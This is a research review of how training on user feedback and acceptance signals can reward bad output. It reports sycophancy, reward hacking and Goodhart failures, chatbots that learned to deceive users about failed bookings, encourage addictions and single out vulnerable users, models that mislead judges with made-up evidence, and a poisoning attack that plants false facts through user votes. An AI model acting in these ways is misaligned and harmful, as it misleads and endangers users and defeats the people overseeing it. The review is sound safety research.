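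The polished style is a form of deceptive inflation, because readers overestimate summaries whose faults they cannot see. An example of overjustification would be an assistant describing every page it had checked to reassure an owner who wanted a short summary. Lang and colleagues' theorem is about choices between pairs, but the same reasoning applies to accepting single outputs if the chance of acceptance rises in proportion to apparent value.

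Modelling what evaluators cannot see helps in some cases. In four small tests with simulated evaluators whose beliefs were known exactly, standard RLHF missed the best policy every time, while a version that took the beliefs into account found it in three. In the fourth, the feedback didn't contain enough information. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no one can tell from feedback on that log how much the evaluator would mind the suppression. A developer would also rarely know users' beliefs as precisely as in these tests.

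### Agreement as a route to acceptance

A user who holds a false belief may prefer an answer that confirms it. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to go along with what a user thinks even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases it. Let A be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Let r be its reward and s the strength of the optimisation. For an idealised policy that balances reward against KL divergence,

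change in agreement = covariance of A and e^(sr) / average of e^(sr)

with the covariance and the average taken over the original model's responses to the prompt. When optimisation is weak, agreement increases if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrective ones. When it is strong, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can reverse the direction. If the original model never agrees with the false belief, there is nothing to amplify. This fits Zhang's finding that leaky tests rewarded errors the original model was already making.

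Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They added a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions, generated 64 responses to each that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

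The researchers also suspect, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person judging the response also wrote the prompt, because that person may believe the misconception in the prompt. If they are right, acceptance signals are especially exposed to this bias, since the person who accepts a response is normally the person who asked for it.

Sycophancy has sources other than preference training, which may not be the main one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured several kinds of sycophancy at successive stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning, or training by imitation, generally produced the largest increase. Preference training added little or nothing in most cases, though it raised one model's tendency to give in to wrong answers by 7.2 percentage points. Training on acceptance data could still increase sycophancy, since fine-tuning on accepted outputs is a form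 of supervised fine-tuning.

The choice of what to reward still matters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared 40 training runs, 20 with rewards that emphasised particular values and 20 with rewards that suppressed them. Sycophancy, scored from 0 to 6, ended above the neutral baseline in 19 of the runs that emphasised values and below it in all 20 that suppressed them. The pattern is consistent across runs, but most individual differences were too small to distinguish from the baseline with confidence.

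### When a penalty on drift fails

Developers often penalise KL divergence from the original model in the hope that the proxy will remain reliable near it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this approach can fail if the proxy's errors have *heavy tails*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is an output's true utility and X is the error.

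In this invented example, the chance that an output of the original model has an error larger than t is 1/t³. Two new policies make the outputs with the largest errors more likely and otherwise behave like the original.

| Outputs made more likely | Original probability | New probability | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | about 15 | 0.15 |
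| Errors above 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | about 15 | 0.0003 |

Both policies gain the same reward, but the penalty is almost zero for the one that favours rarer and more extreme outputs. A policy can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model by favouring ever rarer and more extreme outputs. If V has light tails, true utility is then no higher than under the original model.

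If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty instead raises true utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues found fairly reassuring evidence in two open reward models, whose score distributions were consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. If 1% of a model's outputs were the best text they found, its KL divergence would be more than 13, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. However, they did not search all possible text, and future reward models may behave differently.

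The assumption that error is independent of quality is harder to defend. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers accurately but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores will then go to mediocre answers, even though the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues think some dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

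*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Which form occurs depends on the tail of the error, meaning the gap between proxy and goal. According to the summary of these results in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation stays useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, and the outlook worsens as the error's tail becomes relatively heavier. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error and the goal are independent, and gives an example in which errors tend to be largest where the goal is smallest. In that example, making the error's tail lighter makes the goal fall faster, so the tails alone don't determine the outcome.

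The heavy-tail argument in its original form does not apply to a yes-or-no acceptance signal. No output can score more than 1, so a policy that produces strange outputs 1% of the time can gain at most one percentage point of acceptance from them. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure they describe. But training on a reward model's log-odds removes this protection, because log-odds have no upper limit. A predicted acceptance probability of 99.9% becomes 6.9 on that scale, and 99.9999% becomes 13.8. Training on the predicted probability instead keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

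The harm from an accepted output has no such limit. A summary with a misplaced comma and one that omits the renewal clause can each count as one acceptance, although the comma costs the firm nothing and the missing clause may cost it two years of payments. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about a stock-trading agent, which has no incentive to seek larger gains or avoid larger losses if its developer caps rewards at a fixed size. A yes-or-no signal is capped in the same way because it doesn't record the size of a gain or loss.

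A small KL divergence limits how much more often a policy can go wrong. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can change by at most the square root of half the KL divergence. At a divergence of 0.08, the share of bad summaries can rise by no more than 20 percentage points. At 2 or above, the limit is 100 points, so it gives no protection. Best-of-1,000 sampling reaches a divergence of about 5.9.

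The limit does not restrict how severe the failures are. If losses have heavy tails, the arithmetic in the table applies to them too. A tiny shift in probability towards the worst outcomes can then greatly raise the average loss with hardly any KL divergence. Training on a bounded signal does little to push the policy towards such outcomes, but it does not push the policy away from them either if users cannot see the danger.

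### What correlation with the target can guarantee

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a more hopeful result. They assume only that the proxy correlates with the true reward under the original policy. They define reward hacking as a fall in true reward, relative to that policy, caused by optimising the proxy. In a traffic simulator, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys when people drive normally. A policy trained to maximise average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left other cars waiting indefinitely.

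If r is the correlation, their theorem states that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

with each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the original policy. Here χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of drift. To calculate it for single outputs, divide each output's new probability by its old one, average the results over the new policy's outputs and subtract 1.

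The bound can separate useful from harmful training in the contract example. Suppose the assistant initially uses each style half the time, and the proxy reward is the exact chance that readers accept a summary. The reward's correlation with quality is then 0.44.

| Policy | Share accepted | Good summaries | χ² | Guaranteed change in good summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 80.75% | 60% | 0 | – |
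| Stops producing visibly bad summaries | 91.5% | 70.6% | 0.18 | a rise of at least 4.6 points |
| Always uses the polished style | 92.5% | 50% | 1 | a fall of at most 48.5 points |

The two changes raise acceptance by similar amounts, but switching to the polished style requires much more drift. Laidlaw and colleagues propose maximising the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ², with its size set by r. Their objective would reward the assistant for dropping visibly bad summaries and penalise it for switching to the polished style. Leaving the model unchanged scores zero, so any policy with a positive score must have improved the true reward. If the developer knows r and finds the best policy for this objective, the average true reward cannot fall, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will rise.

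To estimate r, the developer needs some paired labels for the original model's outputs. The guarantee also covers only the average, not each kind of contract. Chi-squared drift detects the rare, extreme outputs that KL divergence misses. In the heavy-tail example, KL divergence fell from 0.15 to 0.0003 between the two policies, while chi-squared rose from about 100,000 to about 100 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in five settings. In the language-model test, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The original policy scored 16.37, and optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. With a penalty, the score rose to 16.81 using KL divergence and 16.94 using χ², a small difference given the variation between runs. Both results use the best strength for that type of penalty, which a developer without labels could not identify in this way.

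In tasks with many steps, the choice of what to penalise also mattered. A policy that controls insulin can stay close to the original policy's choices at every step and still let a patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. In the glucose simulator, penalising changes in individual choices did not improve on the original policy. Penalising changes in the situations the policy reached, together with its choices there, improved patients' outcomes substantially.

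The bound becomes less useful when the target includes rare but severe failures that users cannot see. If one accepted summary in a thousand leads to a loss of a million pounds, these losses account for most of the variation in true reward, and its correlation with acceptance, r, is close to 0. The penalty then outweighs almost any gain in acceptance, and the method leaves the model nearly unchanged.

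## Training experiments with simulated users

In a live product, nobody can tell when acceptance stops tracking quality, because nobody knows which accepted outputs were bad. Experiments with simulated users avoid this problem by using tasks whose outcomes the experimenter can check, such as whether a flight booking went through. A program plays the user, usually with the help of another language model. The model in training learns only from the simulated user's reactions, but the experimenter also records the outcomes and can compare them with the reactions after every round.

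With simulated users, experimenters can also easily repeat a training run with one thing changed, and they can let a run go badly wrong without hurting anyone.

### Chatbots trained to please simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated ratings in four kinds of conversation (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

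| Conversation | What the user brings | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A harmful habit, such as gambling or theft, and a wish to give in to it | Support for the habit | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event; the booking software returns an error that the user cannot see | No mention of the error | To claim success, cast doubt on the plan, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
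| Advice | Uncertainty about trying something harmful for the first time | The user tries it and enjoys it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's views | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that already had safety training. In each round, it held a new batch of conversations with a language model playing the user, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The top 1/16 of conversations by rating counted as thumbs-up, the bottom 1/16 counted as thumbs-down, and the rest had no label. The researchers then updated the chatbot with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which makes liked outputs more probable and disliked ones less probable without needing two answers to the same prompt. The updated chatbot held the next batch of conversations, so the feedback was always on-policy.

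Before training, the chatbot behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as the ratings rose. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit is thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot calls her plan clever and tells her she would only be borrowing.

Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. A simpler method, training a model to imitate the highest-rated conversations, produced similar results more slowly and less reliably. These results support their view that the feedback causes the pattern, rather than something specific to one model or algorithm.

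The booking conversations resemble the software-installation example from Lang and colleagues, in which an agent learns to suppress error messages. The booking software failed every time, so the best an honest chatbot could do was report the error. The experiment shows which response to a failure gets the best ratings, but not how a chatbot would behave if it could also earn good ratings by completing the booking.

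### When only one user in fifty is easy to mislead

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a difficult truth, so they split the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their habit, and the others did not. The chatbot also saw background notes on the user, which might describe a vulnerable user as overdependent on the chatbot and a non-vulnerable user as able to make their own decisions.

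Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while behaving appropriately with the vast majority. This training run shows the danger of relying on an average J. If J were 0.5 for the majority and −0.5 for the vulnerable 2%, and both groups received the same mix of good and bad replies, the average would still be 0.48.

The chatbot could learn to target vulnerable users even when the detail distinguishing them was unrelated to vulnerability. In one variant, vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target the first group faster than when the notes called them gullible. The researchers suggest that a safety-trained model may be more careful with someone described as gullible, and so take longer to learn that harmful replies earn high ratings.

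In another variant, the openings were identical, so the chatbot could infer the user's type only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. Half the users in these variants were vulnerable. If the same rates applied to 1,000 users of whom 20 were vulnerable, the chatbot would behave harmfully towards 15 vulnerable users and 196 others. But Williams and colleagues expect the rates to change with the share of vulnerable users, because a chatbot that cannot tell users apart is rewarded less for harmful replies when most users dislike them.

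### Safety data, filters and standard tests

The researchers first mixed ordinary safety training into every round, using public datasets of preferences about harmful and harmless responses. This had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tested four versions of this filter:

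- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour
- a written set of principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2
- the general instruction again, but with vetoed conversations used as thumbs-down examples

Filtering often reduced harm, but no version of the filter was best in every case. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. The filter let many of these conversations through, even though it had access to the booking error and its instructions described hiding such an error from the user as deceptive.

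In the therapy and politics conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot trained on the rest still became harmful. A filter can discard the worst replies without changing which of the others users prefer. If users rate the borderline replies higher, training will keep pushing the chatbot in that direction.

Williams and colleagues ran two standard public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Training often left the scores unchanged, even when every user had rewarded harmful behaviour. When 2% of therapy users were vulnerable, the scores matched those of the original model. Adding safety data improved the scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer, so a developer who relied on these tests might have thought the problem was solved.

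A chatbot trained on the advice conversations also learned to hide failed bookings, so the harmful behaviour was not tied to the exact training prompts. The tests didn't contain the situations that triggered it. A model judging conversations like those used in training identified the blatant cases but often missed the subtler ones in booking and advice. Only someone with access to such conversations, normally the developer, can run this check.

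GPT-4o-mini also supplied most of the harm scores, and it counted encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful only if its input showed that the user was gullible. The researchers estimate that without this information it could report a harm rate of at most about 85%.

The chatbots' written reasoning was also an unreliable warning sign. When the researchers asked a trained therapy chatbot to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as being in the user's interest. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its reply.

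### Learning from reactions for weeks

Williams and colleagues stopped training when the ratings levelled off. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when a small model trains on its own work every night for weeks or months. The study covers 127 runs, called "lives", some a year long.

Most runs used a 0.6-billion-parameter model as an agent in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent reads a shopper's request, searches the shop and tries to buy a suitable product. It attempted 30 requests a day, and a simulated shopper reacted to most of the attempts. Each night, a judge chose which attempts to learn from, and the agent trained on these "lessons" together with recent ones from earlier nights. A regular exam on 50 separate requests scored how well the agent's purchases matched what the shopper wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100.

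Kongsilp compared five judges. This table shows the first experiment's results for four of them. The fifth, a separate model that reads users' reactions, came later.

| Who chose the lessons | Basis for the choice | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | The benchmark's own score | 63.2 |
| The shopper's stated verdict | The kind of reaction the shopper gave, read without error | 41.6 |
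| The agent | Its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| The agent, with feedback | Its own steps and purchase, and the shopper's words | 23.1 |
| Nobody | No training | 14.2 |

An agent that judged itself initially learned about as fast as one trained on the true outcome, averaging 55 on day 7, but it then lost most of its gains. In year-long runs, agents that used the shopper's words to judge themselves peaked at about 52 in the first week and ended the year at 5. One run trained on the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 after its second week. Changing the design of the trainable part of the model did not prevent the decline.

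The agent mostly learned the narrow skill of completing a purchase. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of training on the true outcome, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. The runs that Kongsilp describes as collapsing are those in which the agent stopped buying. A subtler skill might improve or decay differently.

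### Telling thanks from approval

The fifth judge was a second small model that read the request, what the user did next and what the user said. It never saw the result, and it stayed fixed while the agent trained. It could answer that the attempt was exactly right, acceptable, partly wrong or wrong, or that the reaction was unclear. An unclear reaction produced no lesson. This is called *abstaining*, and it lets a developer leave out doubtful reactions instead of labeling each one right or wrong.

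Kongsilp built three versions of this reader. The first learned from the satisfaction labels in a single dataset. The shopper in that experiment reacted plainly, for example by saying "perfect" only after a fully correct purchase. The agents trained on at most seven lessons in 14 days, but their average score reached 39.7.

The second version learned from a larger model's judgments of 47,800 reactions from many kinds of conversation. It abstained when its confidence fell below a threshold. Kongsilp set the threshold so that the second version would mistake no more than 3% of the negative reactions in a validation set for positive ones. This time the simulated shopper behaved more like a person and might thank the agent for trying, settle for a poor result or move on without comment.

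Two of the five runs did well, with scores of 55 and 57 on day 14. The other three collapsed after the first night and never recovered. The reader had mistaken conversations where the shopper politely gave up for successes. In one case, the shopper wanted loafers and the agent bought nothing, but the shopper thanked it warmly for trying before leaving. The reader gave the attempt the top score with 92% confidence.

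The third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and scored it only if it was. It did not count sarcasm, silence, reluctant acceptance or thanks for the effort as clear verdicts. Kongsilp tested both versions on the same recorded reactions before starting the new runs.

| | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|
| Give-ups and polite complaints read as success | 15.8% | 1.0% |
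| Plain acceptances read as a yes | 70% | 59% |
| Runs that collapsed in two weeks | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A simple calculation can estimate the size of the first-night problem. If practice resembled the first exam, the agent bought nothing in about 24 of the first day's 30 attempts. The simulated shopper gives up after about half of such failures, or about 12 times. With the error rates in the table, the second version would accept about two of these give-ups on the first night, and the third would accept one give-up in about one of every eight runs. The actual results roughly matched this estimate.

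The runs collapsed even though J was positive. The shopper plainly accepted 20% of perfect purchases, and the second version recognised 70% of those acceptances, so its true-accept rate for perfect purchases was at least 14% before counting any praise. Its false-accept rate when the agent bought nothing was about 8%. With a positive J, training moves in the right direction on average, over many small steps with fresh outputs. Here, the agent took up to 40 training steps a night on a handful of lessons, most of which could be failures because it rarely succeeded at first. Once it stopped buying, it had no successes to learn from.

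In seven of 20 runs with one of the three readers, the agent learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those runs ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13 runs, one never learned anything and scored 6, and the rest ended with scores of at least 28. This is stronger evidence than the paper's main result, a correlation of −0.81 across 97 runs between the share of failures among the lessons and the final score. Kongsilp points out that this correlation is partly circular, because an agent that has already collapsed can only produce failures.

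Abstaining also had a drawback. With the third version, four of the five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with the true outcome, but by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22. Their lessons were still mostly correct, with failures making up 2–10%, but they got only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the agents trained on the true outcome. Having so few lessons may explain the decline, although agents in the earlier experiment kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer. Kongsilp suggests testing this directly by limiting an agent trained on the true outcome to two lessons a day.

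The third version's improvement at recognising when users give up is not an independent result either, because Kongsilp designed that version after seeing the second one fail, and its labelling guide contains an example almost identical to the loafer shopper's farewell. Such reactions are hard to classify even for larger models. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the training data wrote politely unhappy reactions itself and then classified half of them as positive.

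### Customers who could not see the result

In the last experiment, Kongsilp used τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes orders or bookings in a database. Success depends on the final state of the database, but the customer sees only the conversation, unlike the WebShop shopper, who knew what the agent had bought. The experiment therefore reproduces the problem of evaluators who see only part of what happened, with a known outcome for every conversation.

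Before any training, the third version of the reader was run on 292 conversations. It marked 34 as yes, and 20 of those were failures. In those 20, it had interpreted the customers correctly, since they had sincerely thanked the agent without knowing that it had, for example, used the wrong payment method. J can be calculated from the yes rates the paper gives for two kinds of task.

| Task | Yes after a success | Yes after a failure | J |
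|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 50% | 6% | 0.50 − 0.06 = 0.44 |
| Airline | 6% | 30% | 0.06 − 0.30 = −0.24 |

Both values are very uncertain because there were only 34 yeses in total. A plausible reason for the negative value is that in some airline tasks the agent should refuse the customer's request, and a customer is more likely to thank an agent that wrongly agrees to a change than one that correctly refuses it.

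Kongsilp then trained agents on airline and retail conversations for 30 days, with three runs for each combination of model size and judge. Failures made up 80% of the lessons the reader accepted. The table shows the share of exam tasks the larger agent (1.7 billion parameters) completed before and after training.

| Exam tasks | Trained on the true outcome | Trained on customers' reactions |
|---|---|---|
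| Airline | 28% → 35% | 25% → 2% |
| Retail | 11% → 6% | 11% → 3% |
| Telecom (never practised) | 32% → 10% | 33% → 8% |

The airline results are consistent with the negative J. Retail results got worse despite the positive J, but the exams were small, and Kongsilp treats changes of less than about 10 points as noise.

The lesson set was 80% failures because the agent failed so often, even though the reader was slightly more likely to accept a success than a failure. The three runs with the larger agent produced about 2,700 conversations. The reader accepted 232 of them, including 47 successes, and the paper reports that the reader accepted 10–20% of all successes. That implies roughly 235 to 470 successes in total and a false-accept rate of about 8%. J for both kinds of task together was therefore slightly positive, between about 0.02 and 0.12.

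Accurate lessons did not guarantee improvement either. Performance fell on telecom tasks, which the agent never practised. About three-quarters of the lessons based on the true outcome were airline conversations, where the small models succeeded most often. The experiment had no untrained comparison runs, so the cause of the drop is uncertain.

The smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did not collapse when trained on customers' reactions. Kongsilp attributes this to the model learning little, but it took in 2.4 lessons a day, almost as many as the larger model's 2.6, so the difference needs another explanation.

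All these findings come from one author, who used small models and mostly three to five runs per condition. Decentralized Science, Inc. funded the study and owns its intellectual property, but the data and code are public. On WebShop, the agent got a second attempt after a failure under every judge except the true outcome, and successful retries became extra training data. Comparisons with the true outcome therefore reflect both the choice of lessons and this difference in training.

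### False facts planted by one user's votes

Users can also mislead the model on purpose, not just by accident as in the experiments so far. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker with only an ordinary user's access, who could choose what to ask and vote on the responses but could not write the responses or touch the training data.

Training on these votes made the model repeat false claims in contexts unlike those the attacker had voted in. The researchers used the same approach to plant facts about invented creatures, false financial news and insecure programming habits. The attack took only hundreds of votes and worked with two training methods, KTO and direct preference optimisation. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only overall ability would probably not notice the attack.

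The attacker's influence on a topic depends on the ratio of their votes to honest votes on that topic. A large user base may therefore offer little protection, because honest users mostly vote on other topics. If the attacker is the only person voting on a particular invented creature, and always approves the false claim and rejects the true one, J for that topic is −1 however well everyone else votes on other topics.

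The experiments do not show how easily this attack would work in a large service. Hillel and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters, and in the main tests the attacker supplied 10% of a training set of only 2,000 examples. They cite research suggesting that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data, but that research was not about votes. Limiting how much each user contributes, or discarding votes on unusual prompts, would also make the attack harder.

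### Clinical advice that changes the recorded outcome

The experiments above all kept a reliable record of what happened. In medicine, a model's advice can change the outcome that gets recorded. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) studied feedback loops between clinical models and the data that later versions learn from. For example, a model in an intensive care unit might wrongly predict that a patient is about to die. If the doctors believe it and switch to palliative care, and the patient then dies, the hospital's records will show a correct prediction.

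In an invented example, 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients would die under normal care. The model gives a warning for 80 of them, and for 90 of the 900 who would have survived. In the worst case, every false warning leads to a death. If the hospital then uses these patients' records to update the model, the next version learns that patients like those 90 die. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) calls this *error amplification*.

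| | True performance | Performance according to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 190 |
| Share of deaths the model predicted | 80 of 100 (80%) | 170 of 190 (89%) |
| Share of warnings that were correct | 80 of 170 (47%) | 170 of 170 (100%) |

The model appears better than it is because its mistakes have changed the records used to judge it. The recorded death partly reflects the model's own advice, even though it looks like a paired label. By contrast, accepting a bad contract summary does not change the contract, so a lawyer could still find the error later.

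The 2022 study by Adam and colleagues simulated this process with past intensive-care records, updating a model each year and recording every false warning as a death. The model's performance on the uncorrupted outcomes deteriorated over the years. The warning threshold that gave the best initial balance of errors produced a false-warning rate of 19%. Raising the threshold to lower that rate to 9% improved long-run performance. When the initial false-warning rate was high, more complex models deteriorated faster because they fit the corrupted records better.

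The researchers also compared two ways of halving the number of errors that reached the records. In one, the model started with a 20% false-warning rate, and a random half of its false warnings had no effect. In the other, the model started at 10%, and all of its false warnings took effect. The first model deteriorated less, even though about the same number of errors reached the records at the first update. This fits the earlier point that random errors do less harm than repeated ones.

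Hospitals often evaluate a new model in a *silent trial*, in which doctors do not see its predictions. Such a trial can measure initial accuracy but cannot reveal error amplification, because the hidden predictions do not affect treatment.

Good advice can also distort the records. If a correct warning leads to treatment that saves the patient, the warning will look like a false alarm in the records. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) finds that when a hospital replaces a risk score that already influences treatment, the new score is miscalibrated, meaning that its stated risks do not match the real ones. A developer who checks an acceptance signal against later outcomes therefore has to know how the model's output affected those outcomes.

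### What simulated users cannot show

A simulated user's error rates depend on the experimenter's choices. Kongsilp's more realistic WebShop shopper praises or plainly accepts about 60% of perfect purchases, and never does either when the agent buys nothing or buys the wrong kind of product. Any such failures counted as accepted therefore came from misreading the shopper, and the results do not measure how often real shoppers approve of bad purchases. The τ²-bench customer can be mistaken about the outcome, but how readily it says thank you depends on another language model.

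Williams and colleagues gave a simulated thumbs-up to exactly the conversations with the highest ratings. Real thumbs-up are much noisier, so harmful behaviour might take far longer to emerge with real users than the few rounds it took in the experiment. The rater was also usually the same kind of model as the chatbot, so some replies may have scored well because of preferences that the two models share but people don't have.

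Most of these simulated users never find out what happened later. A conversation in the booking experiment ends after two turns, but real travellers would arrive at the airport without a ticket. Some would complain, which would give the developer better feedback, while others would stop using the product and disappear from the data. Kongsilp proposes learning from later actions such as returns and cancellations, which politeness affects less than words, but has not tested the idea.

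Williams and colleagues argue that their result does not depend on the average simulated user being realistic, because the chatbot learned to identify and target a group that made up just 2% of users. That makes the result harder to dismiss, but it still requires that some real users reward harmful replies and that the chatbot can recognise those users. They did not test this with real people, partly because repeatedly deploying the chatbot would be expensive and partly for ethical reasons. A live version of the therapy experiment would expose people with addictions to a chatbot that might learn to encourage those addictions.

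## Studies of people judging output they cannot fully check

To measure how often people accept bad output, researchers need output whose quality they know but the judges don't. Several of the main studies date from 2024 or earlier and used models much weaker than today's, so their exact error rates may not apply to current products.

### Higher approval without better answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. Judges assessed outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which, on two tasks:

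- **Reading:** The model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Judges had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
- **Programming:** The model wrote a Python program for a difficult problem. Judges had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. A program counted as correct only if it passed the full set of tests, 34 on average.

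Wen and colleagues' judges were 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering and 10 students who knew Python. The researchers trained them, dropped candidates who were careless or agreed too readily with the model, and paid more for correct verdicts. These judges were probably more careful than most product users would be.

The judges' verdicts were not used as the training signal. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's assessments of similar arguments, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. For the programming task, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests, because judges in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

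| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | False-accept rate | J (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, assessments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 0.1 → −0.2 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 0.2 → −0.1 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 0.3 → 0.1 |

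Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The false-accept rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The J column is estimated from the other figures, assuming that correctness stayed the same and that judges accepted other wrong outputs at the same rate.

In the first row, J clearly turned negative, so further training on these judges' verdicts would have favoured wrong answers. In the second row, J ended too close to zero to tell whether it was positive or negative. The programming judges could still distinguish good programs from bad ones somewhat, perhaps because they could run the programs.

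Judges had three minutes to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read in full, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The result applies best to users who skim, like the owner who files a contract summary without reading the contract.

### What fooled the judges

Before training, the model's bad arguments were often easy to recognize. One might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, or quote evidence unrelated to the question. After training, the model defended the same answer throughout, its invented evidence sounded plausible, and its reasoning errors were subtler. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the judge cited them as a reason for agreeing.

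The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to understand. Judges therefore relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One wrong program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, yet its fault was easier to find. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

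The theory predicts this shift from visible to hidden errors, and it came from ordinary kinds of feedback. When Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, those models became more accurate and judges' false-accept rates rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem.

The programming result looks worse than Zhang's finding that leaky tests did little harm. But Wen and colleagues chose the two easiest tests for each problem, while Zhang used all of the original tests on a different set of tasks. A reward based on the easiest tests is probably worse at separating good programs from bad ones.

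The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code, but did little better than guessing on the model in this study. A detector that catches deliberately trained deception may therefore miss misleading output that develops through ordinary training.

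### Ratings before and after the outcome

Wen's judges gave their verdicts without seeing any consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether feedback improves when people know how things turned out. They asked 200 participants to shop for a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants could not see the relevant features, so they had to ask a chatbot. They decided whether to buy and then rated the chatbot. Those who bought something learned whether it met the requirement. All participants then rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

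Half the participants used a chatbot trained on ratings given immediately after a conversation, and the others used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. A language model supplied these ratings, so the participants only tested the finished chatbots.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
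| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

True utility is 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable one. Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the chat, before the outcome, so a company that collected only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot, even though it was much more useful. For the first chatbot, these ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

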